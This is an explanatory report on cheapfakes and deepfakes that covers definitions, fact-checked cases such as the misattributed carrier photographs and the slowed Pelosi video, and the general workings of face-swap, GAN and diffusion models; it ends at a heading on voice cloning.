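# Cheapfakes and deepfakes: image manipulation with and without AI, and the harms of each

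## What cheapfakes and deepfakes are

A cheapfake is a false picture, video or recording made without generative AI, either by putting a false caption on real material or by altering it with ordinary editing tools. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that a generative AI model has made or altered so that it passes for real. A generative AI model is a machine-learning system that produces new images, video or sound after training on many examples. Both kinds of fake circulate on the same platforms and often concern the same events.

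In early March 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, social media users claimed that Iranian missiles had hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. US Central Command denied it, saying the missiles "didn't even come close" (quoted in Lead Stories, 2026). Central Command was a party to the war, but the fact-checker PolitiFact (2026) found no credible reports that Iran had sunk the ship. One post on X, in Spanish, showed a wrecked flight deck and asked what had happened to "Abraham". The photograph was real, but Payne (2026) established in *Photo Does NOT Show Damage To The Deck* that it shows crews in 1967 repairing a different carrier, USS Forrestal, after a deadly fire in the Gulf of Tonkin. Other users shared a picture of the Lincoln in flames, which Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) identifies as AI-generated.

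Either picture could have given someone scrolling past it the same false belief. The person who posted the old photograph only had to find it and write a sentence to go with it. The picture of the burning Lincoln required a generative model, although by 2026 the user may also have had to write only about a sentence. A fact-checker can find the original of the Forrestal photograph, but the Lincoln picture never had one. The same rumour also spread with footage from an old video game, according to a fact-check cited by PolitiFact. That footage is computer graphics with a false caption and involves no generative AI, so it fits among the cheapfakes, if a little awkwardly.

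Falsified photographs are much older than computers. Retouchers once worked in the darkroom with scalpels and paintbrushes. Farid's *Mitigating the Harms of Manipulated Media* dates attempts to alter the historical record with airbrushed images to the early 1900s. In his view, the risk has grown because people can now make, distribute and amplify distortions so easily, not because the distortion is fundamentally new.

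### Where the two words come from

"Deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The word began as the username of a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos in which he had put famous women's faces on the performers' bodies, a technique known as a face swap. According to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*, he had developed his algorithm with open-source software, and the forum's other users later posted videos of film actresses and a former First Lady. The practice spread quickly once it no longer took much skill. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, users had an easy-to-use application, FakeApp, that ran the algorithm for them. Reddit banned the forum in February, about three months after it opened.

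VICE's reporter found these videos startlingly believable, but Paris (2018), in *Britt Paris on media manipulation and the audiovisual fake*, a conference talk for journalists, said that they would fool nobody who looked closely and that fooling people was not necessarily the point. Paris, a media scholar then at the research institute Data & Society, had collected roughly 50 examples of manipulated video and treated deepfakes as one small category. She found the rest more banal but about as risky.

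*Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (Paris and Donovan, 2019), a report for Data & Society, defined "cheap fake" as a term for images manipulated without AI. The institute credits Paris and Donovan with coining the term, but it was in use before the report came out. They had used it themselves that June in a Slate article, which MIT's *Slowing down footage* quotes. On 29 May, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, writing with the journalist Quinta Jurecic, had already written that such fakes were "now sometimes called" cheapfakes or shallowfakes. Paris and Donovan may well have used the term even earlier somewhere else.

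In May 2019, doctored videos made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk or unwell. Chesney and Citron had been among the most prominent people warning about deepfakes, yet in *About That Pelosi Video*, Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) concluded that existing technology could already cause serious harm. They thought cheapfakes were comparatively easy to detect and, in theory, to debunk, especially when an authentic recording of the event exists. But they worried that the authentic recording usually fails to reach as many people as the fake.

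### Paris and Donovan's spectrum

Paris and Donovan define a deepfake as a video altered with some form of machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces". They define a cheap fake as an audiovisual manipulation made with cheaper, more accessible software, or with no software at all. Their examples include editing in Photoshop, speeding up or slowing down footage, using lookalikes, and "re-contextualizing", which means relabelling footage of one event as another.

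Paris and Donovan arranged these techniques on a spectrum. The methods at one end need experimental machine learning. Toward the other end, the techniques become less technically sophisticated and more people can use them. These include editing with programs that are free to download and easy to use, and finally methods that need no software, where the faker only has to stage a scene or misdescribe an existing one. In one case of this last kind, manipulators in rural India took a video, misidentified its time and events, and used it to back false claims of child kidnapping, and violence followed. Paris and Donovan point out that nearly anyone could reproduce the method, and that forensic analysis has less to work with than in an edited file because "there are no pixels out of order".

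Paris and Donovan place miscaptioned clips and AI-generated video on the same spectrum because they hold that the truth of a recording has never been stable, and that it depends on who interprets the recording and with what authority. Paris gave an example in a 2018 talk. In 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. At the officers' trial, the defence played the video in slow motion, which made King's involuntary movements look to some like attempts to get up. A juror said afterwards that the slow version had made all the difference. The jurors presumably knew they were watching slow motion, so "fake" is hardly the right word, but the case shows that a genuine recording can mislead without any change to what the camera captured.

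The spectrum ranks techniques by the skill they require and how accessible they are. A technique's place on it is no evidence of how often people use the technique or how much damage it does. The ranking also assumes that techniques requiring more skill are less accessible. The abstract of *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* describes the deepfake process as the most dependent on computing power and the least accessible to the public. That was a fair summary of the best work in 2019, but FakeApp was already a partial exception a year and a half earlier, and editing by typed instruction is a much clearer one.

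### How far the definitions agree

The Forrestal photograph is a cheap fake by Paris and Donovan's definition, even though nobody altered the image. Computer scientists have often used the term in the same way. In *Grand Challenge On Detecting Cheapfakes*, Dang-Nguyen, Khan and colleagues (2023) set a research competition entirely about genuine images paired with false or unrelated claims, which they called "re-contextualized cheapfakes".

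Other writers use "cheapfake" only for material that someone has altered. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry defines it as "altered media" changed with conventional, affordable technology, and cites the 2019 report. However, the entry also lists lookalikes, which involve no alteration. CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, an overview from a research centre on news and technology, mentions material out of context and cheap fakes as two separate worries of fact-checkers, but then explains cheap fakes as information recontextualised into a false narrative, so the two categories overlap.

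Counting old footage with new captions as cheapfakes makes their total number much larger. The definition also affects which remedies can work, because software that looks for signs of tampering may catch a spliced photograph but can't catch an unaltered one with a new caption.

The term "deepfake" is even looser, and definitions disagree on whether it covers the burning Lincoln. Paris and Donovan's definition would exclude it both as a still image and for its subject, because the definition covers videos of human bodies and faces. Chesney and colleagues would also exclude it, because they define a deepfake as highly realistic synthetic video or audio that makes real people seem to say or do what they never did. The UK government's *Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation* (2019), published six days before Paris and Donovan's report, would include it. It defines a deepfake as content that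 someone has manipulated with "advanced software" to change how a person, object or environment appears. That definition doesn't mention AI, so it would also cover the work of a film studio's effects department.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, tried to measure how much definitions of the term differ across academic research. They took the 1,000 results that Google Scholar ranked most relevant from November 2017 to May 2025 and kept 826 peer-reviewed papers. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to extract and classify each paper's definition. A fifth of the papers (167) had no clear definition. The table below classifies the remaining 659, some of which appear in more than one row because they discussed several types.

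| Dimension | Category | Papers | Share of 659 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity source | One identity replaces another, as in a face swap | 628 | 95.3% |
| | The same person with changed attributes, such as age or expression | 60 | 9.1% |
| | A wholly invented person | 39 | 5.9% |
| Intent | Deceptive | 624 | 94.7% |
| | Non-deceptive, such as film or teaching | 110 | 16.7% |
| Extent of the change | The whole identity or scene | 519 | 78.8% |
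| | Selected features only | 193 | 29.3% |

Liu and colleagues interpret this as "substantial heterogeneity". The definitions range from malicious face swaps to medical images that researchers generate to protect patients' privacy, but most papers appear to cluster around one meaning, with few at the extremes. In 470 papers, or 71.3%, the definition includes the deceptive, wholesale replacement of one identity by another, which is roughly what the Reddit user was doing in 2017.

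Some of that crowding may come from the method. Where a paper did not define deepfakes, the model inferred a definition, but a paper that studies only face swaps may still accept that other things are deepfakes. In 120 papers, the model's reasoning supported one category and its answer gave another. The researchers had to settle those cases by hand, so the small categories are only roughly reliable. All three options under identity source also assume a person, so an image of a burning ship has no obvious place among them.

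Many recent fakes show ships, buildings and explosions, so a definition of "deepfake" that requires a face now leaves out too much. From here on, "deepfake" means anything that a generative model makes or alters to pass for a real record, whether or not it shows a person. "Cheapfake" is used in Paris and Donovan's broad sense, and "shallowfake" means the same thing. The term covers miscaptioned media and edited media. Miscaptioned media is real, unaltered material presented with a false account of what, when, where or whom it shows. Edited media is real material that someone has changed with conventional software.

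This usage classifies fakes by the tool used, regardless of effort. Someone who types one sentence into an AI image generator makes a deepfake, while a retoucher who spends a week altering a photograph by hand makes a cheapfake. Despite the name, then, a cheapfake is not necessarily low-skill.

### Intent, and the three harms

Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person sharing it believes it. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. In 2018, Paris limited "misinformation" to falsehoods without intent to deceive and added that disinformation has political motives. Under either set of definitions, the same file can be disinformation when the first person shares it and misinformation when others forward it by honest mistake.

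Miscaptioned media is unusual because it can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Whoever posted the Forrestal photograph with a question about "Abraham" may have sincerely believed it showed the Lincoln. In another case from the same weeks, Full Fact traced the false account to xAI's chatbot Grok, which had wrongly identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as being from Tel Aviv. By contrast, a person who asks a generative model for a picture of a burning carrier knows that no camera took it. They might still mean it as a joke, and people who share it later may not know where it came from.

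Writers on deepfakes tend to name similar harms. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) lists sexual abuse material, fraud, the manipulation of voters and threats to national security. In *Configuring Fakes*, Paris (2021) gathered more than 200 examples from 2016 to 2021, made with AI or with unsophisticated methods, and charted the techniques against the resulting harms. Three harms matter most for comparing the two kinds of fake: disinformation, which here includes both elections and wars; non-consensual sexual imagery, meaning real or fabricated sexual pictures or videos of a person, made or shared without that person's consent; and fraud, in which the faker seeks money or something else of value.

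How convincing a fake must be, and to how many people, depends on the harm. Disinformation usually has to reach a large audience, part of which may already want to believe it. A fraudster may need to convince only one person, and only until a payment is made, but that person often has a reason to be careful. Sexual imagery can do harm without convincing anyone. Even if Paris was right that the Reddit videos would not have fooled anyone who looked closely, they still harmed the women whose faces were in them.

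## How images are falsified without AI

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google and several fact-checking organisations, gives the most detailed classification of misleading images. The researchers trained 83 people to read English-language fact checks and record how each image misled. The categories describe the method used, regardless of the image's subject.

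A context manipulation pairs an image with a false statement about what it shows or where it came from. A content manipulation changes the picture itself, and the change is meant to look like part of the original. A text-based image makes its false claim in words, and the rest of the picture hardly matters. An image can belong to more than one category. The researchers added a category for fake official documents partway through the work because they kept finding them.

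These categories only partly match the two kinds of cheapfake. Most context manipulations are miscaptioned media. Content manipulation includes edited media, but also AI-generated images, which count as deepfakes in this report. A card that shows only a false medical claim is hardly a cheapfake, since it isn't presented as a record of anything. The typology covers only still images, so it has no category for slowed-down video.

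### False captions

Miscaptioning takes the least skill. Dufour and colleagues divide it into false claims about when an image was taken, where it was taken, who or what it shows, and the circumstances of the event.

In October 2026 an X user shared footage of a mass rally in Greece as if it were new. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Protests in Greece in 2026* (2026) dates it to 28 February 2025, when demonstrators marked the second anniversary of a deadly train crash. Greeks did protest against a visit by the US Secretary of State on the day the video went viral, but the video doesn't show that protest. The same month, people shared a clip of the coast at Chittagong, Bangladesh, claiming it showed hundreds of ships stuck in the Strait of Hormuz. Full Fact's *Viral clip shows Bangladesh coast not ships stuck in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) identified the location from the shoreline. Full Fact's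 *Video shows street vendors in Spain* (2026) covers a video of ordinary street vendors in Madrid, whom users had described as people selling goods from looted French shops. *AMMeBa* gives an example of false identity, a supposed photograph of the world's smallest bird that actually shows a figurine of a chickadee.

One caption can get several things wrong. *ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (Aneja, Midoglu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a photograph of President Obama and Anthony Fauci at a US government laboratory in Maryland in 2014, where they had gone to learn about an Ebola vaccine. The false caption said the visit took place in Wuhan in 2015 and concerned a "bat" project. Other captions fit none of the four subtypes, for example because they misstate who made the picture. A picture edited as satire can also count as a context manipulation if another person reposts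 it without saying it is satire, because Dufour and colleagues blame mainly the missing context.

Miscaptioning leaves the original intact, and often an earlier copy is still online with a more accurate caption. One clip used often during the 2026 Iran war shows a market fire in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, filmed from a moving vehicle in August 2020. On 4 March 2026, *Massive fire at US consulate in Dubai after drone attack?* (Sharon, 2026) debunked a video of the same fire, possibly a different clip, that users had presented as the US consulate in Dubai burning. Later that month, people posted the clip filmed from the vehicle as footage of Dubai's international airport on fire. The claim was plausible because a drone had hit a fuel tank near the airport on 16 March and started a large fire, as *Old UAE Fire Video Falsely Linked to Dubai Airport Drone Attack* (Alphonso, 2026) explains.

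Full Fact traced the airport version to a Facebook post from August 2020. Its Nepali caption reported a massive fire in "Ajman, Dubai", which was slightly wrong, as Ajman is a separate city. The road in the clip matched Google Street View images of a street in Ajman, 12 miles from the airport. On 8 June users shared the clip again, this time claiming it showed an Iranian attack on energy infrastructure in Tel Aviv, according to Full Fact's *Video shows 2020 market fire in UAE*. By October users were sharing it as a strike on an Israeli oil facility, and Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) was the charity's third check of the footage.

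### Captions written on the picture

When a false claim is written on an image, people who receive the image see the claim even if they never saw the original post. A claim in the text of a post has to be written again if someone saves the image and uploads it elsewhere. Dufour and colleagues call images that carry their own claim "self-contextualizing", and were surprised to find that these made up the majority of context manipulations. One example is a visualisation of a temple in Mayapur, West Bengal, with overlaid text that presents it as the design of the Ram Mandir, a different Indian temple then under construction.

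Some of these images imply a false claim without stating it, by setting a few words beside two or more pictures. The overlaid text changes the file, but no viewer would take it for part of the scene, so these images still count as miscaptioned in this report.

The finding covers only images that English-language fact-checkers chose to examine, up to November 2023. Fact-checkers may find it easier to write about a picture with its claim printed on it than one that has lost its caption, so the true share of pictures with printed claims could be lower.

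### Cutting, cropping and joining

Cropping removes the edges of a picture, and selective cutting removes what came before or after a moment of video. What remains is real, but the missing context can mislead viewers. An ordinary smartphone can do both kinds of editing.

On 23 May 2019, Donald Trump tweeted a Fox video that seemed to show Nancy Pelosi stammering through a news conference. The clip used roughly 30 seconds of a 21-minute briefing, according to the Washington Post report *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* (Harwell, 2019). Scripps News compared it with a livestream. The clip shows Pelosi tripping over the phrase "custody of the Border Patrol" and then moves on, leaving out the coherent argument she was making about the deaths of migrant children. Her deputy chief of staff called the video "doctored", but the PolitiFact fact-check *Viral video of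 Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* (Valverde, 2019) found that nobody had manipulated her voice in this clip. A viewer needs the full briefing to see what the editor left out.

Joining real recordings takes slightly more work. In October 2026 users shared a video as footage from a Flydubai flight on which someone had reportedly stabbed a pilot. According to Full Fact's *Video of Flydubai plane isn’t from Israel flight attack incident* (2026), the video combined pictures of a different flight over Dubai with sound from a 2022 video of turbulence. Both halves were real and the originals survive, but a person who finds only one original might still believe the other half of the video.

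### Changing the speed: the Pelosi video

The more famous Pelosi video shows a speech she gave on 22 May 2019 at a conference of the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted about three minutes of the speech, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Within two days the video had at least 2.4 million views, according to Valverde.

Reports differ on how much the video was slowed. Harwell says that Post journalists and outside researchers measured it at about 75% of its original speed. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show House Speaker Pelosi Drunk As A Skunk* (2019) also gives a slowdown of about 25%. But Associated Press (2019) cites the forensics expert Hany Farid as saying that the video was slowed *by* 75%, which would leave it at a quarter of its original speed.

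Playing time is the original time divided by the speed. At 75% speed, 60 seconds of speech last 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 seconds. At 25% speed they would last four minutes, which is too slow for anyone to mistake for tipsiness, so the Post's figure of 75% must be right. Readers can check it against C-SPAN's recording. The altered clip begins at 6:02, as TribLive notes, and three minutes at 75% speed cover two and a quarter minutes of the original, so the clip should end near 8:17.

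The video's frames also fit this account. At 30 frames a second, three seconds of footage contain 90 frames, but slowing the footage to last four seconds requires 120. The simplest software supplies the extra 30 by repeating some frames. Matthew Stamm, an engineer whom Valverde consulted, found duplicate frames in a number and pattern that he thought unlikely in an original video.

Slowing a recording also lowers its pitch, because each sound wave takes longer to play. At 75% speed every frequency drops to 75% of what it was. There are 12 semitones in an octave, and an octave is a halving or doubling of frequency, so the change in semitones is

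12 × log₂(0.75) ≈ −4.98

or about five semitones down. A voice at 200 hertz, an ordinary pitch for a woman, would fall to 150 hertz, near the top of the usual range for men. Many viewers would have noticed that something was wrong with the recording, rather than with Pelosi.

The maker of the video apparently avoided deepening her voice. Harwell reports that someone seems to have adjusted the pitch to bring it closer to her natural voice, and one of Valverde's experts, Siwei Lyu, found signs of stretching in the audio. Software can stretch speech without deepening it by cutting the sound into very short overlapping slices and spreading them over a longer time, repeating some where necessary. Each slice keeps its original pitch. The result is a recognisable voice in which every vowel and pause lasts a third longer, which sounds a lot like drunk speech. Many video players do this automatically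 when a viewer chooses a slower speed, so this step needed no expertise.

Valverde's experts warned that intent is harder to prove, because streaming or encoding faults can also distort a recording. Such faults seem unlikely to explain a steady slowdown with the pitch restored. Politics WatchDog said that it had never claimed Pelosi was drunk and couldn't control what commenters thought. C-SPAN's original was available throughout, but in August 2020 PolitiFact debunked another clip altered to make Pelosi seem to slur her speech. TikTok removed that clip, but Facebook left it up.

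### The dispute over the Acosta clip

On 7 November 2018, a White House intern tried to take a microphone from the CNN reporter Jim Acosta at a press conference. Hours later the press secretary, Sarah Sanders, tweeted a clip as proof that he had "put his hands on a young woman", and the White House suspended his press pass. *Fact-checking distorted video Sarah Sanders used* (Tobias, 2018) reports that the clip repeats one moment six times without sound, so viewers can't hear Acosta say "Pardon me, ma'am".

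MIT's teaching page *Speeding up footage* presents the Acosta clip as a plain case of acceleration, but experts disagreed at the time. In *Expert*, an Associated Press report from the next day, the video producer Abba Shapiro compared the clip frame by frame with the agency's footage. He found that the clip froze and then sped up as Acosta's arm came down, and he thought this "too precise to be an accident". PetaPixel's *White House Slammed for Sharing ‘Doctored’ Video* (2018) reports that Slate found three duplicate frames just before the arm moved.

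The clip came from Paul Joseph Watson, an editor at the conspiracy website Infowars. He told BuzzFeed News that he had only downloaded a GIF from another site's Twitter account, zoomed in and converted it back to video. Watson is an unreliable source, but his account would explain much of what the experts saw. Television footage has 29.97 frames a second, and a typical GIF has about 10. An arm movement that lasts a fifth of a second takes six frames on television but only two in such a GIF, so the arm appears to jump. When software turns the GIF back into video, it fills the gaps with repeated or blended frames.

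In *Did the White House Doctor a Video?*, Butler tested the accusation by treating each frame of the tweeted clip as a blend of at most two frames from C-SPAN's recording and using a form of regression to find which two. If nobody had changed the timing, the matched frames should lie along a straight line, and a faster passage should make the line steeper. Apart from a few freezes, the slope was fairly constant. During most of the disputed movement, the tweeted clip ran slower than C-SPAN's.

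Butler averaged the speed over neighbouring frames, which could hide a jump of one or two frames, roughly the scale of what Shapiro described. But both men saw freezes, which a crude conversion would produce without any intent, so an accident seems more likely than tampering. The clip was misleading either way, because it left out the sound and most of the exchange. If Watson told the truth about how he made it, the worst problems were the selective cutting and Sanders's description of the clip.

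### Pasting, erasing and altering text

To make viewers believe an object was in a scene, an editor cuts it out of another picture, resizes it and matches its colour, light and sharpness to the new surroundings. *AMMeBa* includes the example of a shark in a flooded subway. To hide that a person was there, an editor covers them with background. After Nikolai Yezhov fell from favour, Soviet retouchers airbrushed him out of a 1937 photograph with Stalin. An editor can also change a photograph's mood without adding or removing anything. In 1994, Time magazine darkened O. J. Simpson's police photograph on its cover, which made him look more sinister. Newsweek ran the same photograph without darkening it, so readers could compare the two.

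Altering the words on a sign or vehicle affects fewer pixels but can change an image's whole meaning. In one picture, the editor replaced the name "Singapore Airlines" on the side of an aircraft. Dufour and colleagues note that such edits can be harder to detect than others because lettering often sits on flat, bright surfaces that give software little to analyse.

A crude paste takes minutes, while a good one may take a skilled editor hours. Pasting leaves at least one original photograph, and fact-checkers who find it can show exactly what the editor changed. They can't do this if the editor started from an unpublished picture. Photographing the fake on a screen also removes some traces of editing, because the new file has the consistent noise of a real camera, though most people who do this probably aren't trying to hide anything.

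### Fake screenshots, news captions and documents

Other fakes rely on viewers' trust in a familiar layout. A chyron is the caption strip across the bottom of a television news picture. Viewers know it isn't part of the scene, but they assume the broadcaster added it. A faker can therefore put an invented chyron over a real image without having to blend it into the scene.

Fake screenshots similarly mislead people into believing that a particular person or newspaper published the words shown. Some websites generate imitation social media posts on request, and some fakers mock up entire news articles. Genuine screenshots can mislead too. Dufour and colleagues found that people shared screenshots of real news articles taken before the publisher corrected an error, so the mistake still appeared to have the newspaper's authority.

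Fake official documents range from a sheet of text with one logo to elaborate replicas of letterhead and seals. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people circulated "vaccine exemption cards" and instructions falsely attributed to public health bodies. The maker may alter a real notice or invent the whole document, sometimes including the organisation, in which case there is no original to find. A fact-checker can look for a notice on the organisation's website, or for a post on the account of the person said to have written it, but a missing post proves little by itself because people delete posts.

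### Lookalikes and staging

Paris and Donovan also list lookalikes as cheap fakes. Lookalikes and staged scenes need no software, but they still take skill. Staging a scene requires a suitable place and people who can act, and a lookalike has to resemble the person being imitated.

The best-known film suspected of being staged is the Patterson–Gimlin film of 1967, which supposedly shows Bigfoot walking beside a creek in California. Some people still defend it, but experts regard it as a hoax, presumably with a person in a costume. If so, the camera recorded what was in front of it, and there is no alteration to find or unedited version to compare it with. Evidence of staging has to come from something implausible in the scene or from outside the film, such as a participant's confession.

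### Why people still use these methods

Miscaptioning takes almost no effort, and the same footage can be reused for years. In March 2026, social media users passed off a video of a 2015 explosion in China as an attack on Tel Aviv. Full Fact had already seen the clip with a false Tel Aviv caption in October 2024 and with a false caption about Ukraine in 2022.

Real footage shared with a false description also has real light, texture and movement, and shows real people reacting. In August 2026, an X user praised a rescuer's heroism in the Nepal floods and attached a video of men escaping from mud. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Nepal Flood Rescue Of People Trapped In Mud* (2026) identifies the men as miners who tumbled out of a collapsed gold mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2023. The danger and the cheering onlookers were real, so a viewer who examined the video for signs of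 fakery would have found none.

Forensic software also has difficulty detecting unaltered images with false captions, which Aneja and colleagues consider much harder to detect than tampered images. In an experiment they cite, people without access to search engines correctly judged whether a caption belonged to a picture only about 65% of the time.

Dufour and colleagues take the lasting popularity of false context as a sign that it works. But they didn't measure its effect on viewers, and people might keep using such an easy method even if it rarely worked.

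The main constraint on miscaptioning is that suitable material must already exist. Old footage of fires, crowds and explosions is plentiful, but a recording of a particular politician confessing to a crime he didn't commit is unlikely to exist. A forger might approximate one by splicing together real speeches or hiring a lookalike, but either would take far more work than writing a caption.

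## How generative models make false images, video and voices

A generative model can produce a recording of something that no camera or microphone captured, so the faker doesn't have to find suitable material first. All the methods below use neural networks, which are very long formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train a network, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce this error, called the loss. The network learns patterns from the examples, such as what a nose looks like or how a vowel sounds, so nobody has to write rules for them.

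### Face swaps

The Reddit user made the 2017 face swaps with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture of a face into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into a picture. A colour picture 256 pixels square contains 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, while the list might have about a thousand. Because the list is so short, training pushes the encoder to keep the information most useful for rebuilding the face.

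For a swap, the faker trains one encoder and two decoders. Suppose he wants to put a politician's face on an actor. Pictures of both people go through the same encoder, E, but the politician's pictures then go to one decoder, D_P, and the actor's to another, D_A. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey of the technique, give the training goal of an autoencoder as the smallest possible average distance between a picture and its reconstruction. With two people the loss is

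L = average of ‖x_P − D_P(E(x_P))‖ + average of ‖x_A − D_A(E(x_A))‖

where x_P is a picture of the politician and x_A a picture of the actor. The double bars mean: subtract one picture from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. A perfect reconstruction would score zero. The training data contains no swapped faces at all, only ordinary pictures of each person.

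The swap comes afterwards. The faker puts a frame of the actor through the shared encoder but rebuilds it with the politician's decoder:

swapped face = D_P(E(x_A))

The result looks like the politician with the actor's expression. *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) gives a rough explanation. The encoder handles both people, so it learns to extract what varies between frames, such as expression and head angle. Each decoder rebuilds only one person, so it can supply the features that stay the same. The loss does not guarantee this clean a division, so developers encouraged it with techniques such as randomly warping the training pictures. According to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), warping helps the network fit an identity to differently shaped faces.

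Software then blends the new face into the frame. *MesoNet* (2018), an early paper on detecting these videos, explains that the generated face has the same lighting and expression as the actor's. The hair, body and room are unchanged, so a face swap is similar to pasting. The events in the video did happen, but to somebody else, and the original footage usually exists somewhere. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) describes a harder case, in which the faker films a willing actor and publishes only the swapped version.

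This design works only for the two people in the training pictures, so each new pair requires training again. Li and colleagues describe later methods without that limit. Face-recognition software already reduces a face to a list of numbers that stays much the same across photographs of one person. A network that takes such a list as input can train once on many people and then swap the faces of people who were not in the training pictures, sometimes from a single photograph.

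### Adversarial networks

Autoencoders tend to produce slightly blurred faces, partly because of the loss function used to train them. Suppose a pixel on the edge of an eyelash is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If the loss is the squared error, predicting either black or white gives an average loss of 0.5, but predicting mid-grey gives only 0.25. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards grey, and a face with many such pixels looks soft.

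A generative adversarial network, or GAN, adds a second network that penalises this softness. The generator, G, turns a random list of numbers, z, into a picture. The discriminator, D, receives both real and generated pictures and outputs the probability that each is real. Engineers train the two against each other on one formula, which Li and colleagues write as

min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

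where x is a real picture. Training the discriminator raises the total, and training the generator lowers it. If the discriminator gives a fake only a 10% chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If a better generator brings that chance up to 50%, the term falls to log 0.5, about −0.69. A grey eyelash is easy to tell from a real one, so the generator's training moves away from it.

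GANs made generated faces much sharper, including the faces of people who don't exist, and developers soon added the same adversarial loss to face-swapping models. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) credit the competition between the two networks with better skin texture and more consistent lighting. But the networks can be hard to keep in balance, and GANs worked best on narrow subjects such as faces. With diffusion models, it became common to generate pictures of almost anything from a typed description.

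### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, engineers take real pictures, spoil them with random noise, and train a network to predict the noise. They add it in many small steps. At each step, in Li and colleagues' notation, a program multiplies every pixel by √(1 − β) and adds noise with variance β, a small number that the engineers choose. These steps combine into a single formula for the picture after t steps:

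x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x₀ is the original picture and ε is the noise, one random value per pixel. The number a is the product of all the (1 − β) factors so far. It starts near 1, when the picture is almost intact, and ends near 0, when the picture is almost all noise.

The network receives the noisy picture, the step number t, and a numerical version of the picture's caption, c. Its output is a guess at the noise, ε̂. The usual training loss is the squared error of that guess:

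L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c)‖²

Four grey pixels are enough to show the arithmetic. Black is −1, white is 1, and a = 0.64 at this step, so √a = 0.8 and √(1 − a) = 0.6. The predicted noise in the table is made up, but a half-trained network might produce something like it.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x₀ | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Noise, ε | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
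| Noisy picture, 0.8x₀ + 0.6ε | 0.94 | −0.12 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| Predicted noise, ε̂ | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Estimated original, (x_t − 0.6ε̂) ÷ 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.450 | −0.475 | −0.750 |

The original has two light pixels followed by two dark ones. The noise hides that pattern, and the estimate recovers it fairly well. The loss for this example is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.10, and training would adjust the network to reduce it.

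To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise with no photograph underneath. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. After dozens of rounds, a picture has formed. The user's prompt takes the place of the caption used in training. During training, a noisy picture captioned "an aircraft carrier on fire" nearly always had a carrier and flames underneath, so with that prompt the network treats whatever doesn't fit a burning carrier as noise. Starting from different random noise produces a different picture of a burning carrier.

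Diffusion training also uses a squared error, but the pictures don't come out grey and blurry. The program's estimate is blurred in early rounds, but it moves the picture only part of the way towards that estimate. Over the rounds, the random starting noise pushes each uncertain pixel towards one value or another. Many systems save computing by running the whole process on an autoencoder's short list of numbers and decoding the result into pixels only at the end.

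Some image generators are instead autoregressive, which means they produce a picture part by part and use the finished parts to predict the next one. Language models produce text in much the same way. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 was autoregressive, as *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* explains. The user can't tell the difference between the two kinds of image generator, because both turn a sentence into a picture.

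### Editing a real photograph

The same models can change part of a photograph and keep the rest. One way is to mark the part to change with a mask. In a simple diffusion version, after each round the program resets every pixel outside the mask to the original photograph, with noise added to match that round, so only the masked part changes. Because the network processes the whole picture together, the new part usually has shadows, colours and grain that suit its surroundings. An editor who pastes by hand has to match these himself.

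OpenAI's *image generation* guide for developers demonstrates editing with a mask, using a photograph of a sunlit lounge and a prompt asking for a pool containing a flamingo. The guide also covers editing without a mask, where the user supplies a photograph, types what should change, and types further corrections if the result isn't right. One common way to train a model for this is to show it many examples, each containing an original picture, an instruction and the edited picture. The model learns to use both the original and the instruction to guide its output, much as it would use a caption.

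A model asked to edit a picture may change more than the user wanted, because it can redraw the entire picture. OpenAI warns that a higher "complexity" setting can introduce unwanted changes, and suggests a lower one for focused edits such as changing a background or a sign. Changing the words on a sign used to take a careful retoucher working in Photoshop.

Current image models include OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6, which comes in versions called Sunburst and Flare, and Google's Nano Banana 2. Ideogram advertises that its model, Ideogram 4.6, can edit part of an image without changing the rest.

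### Cloning a voice

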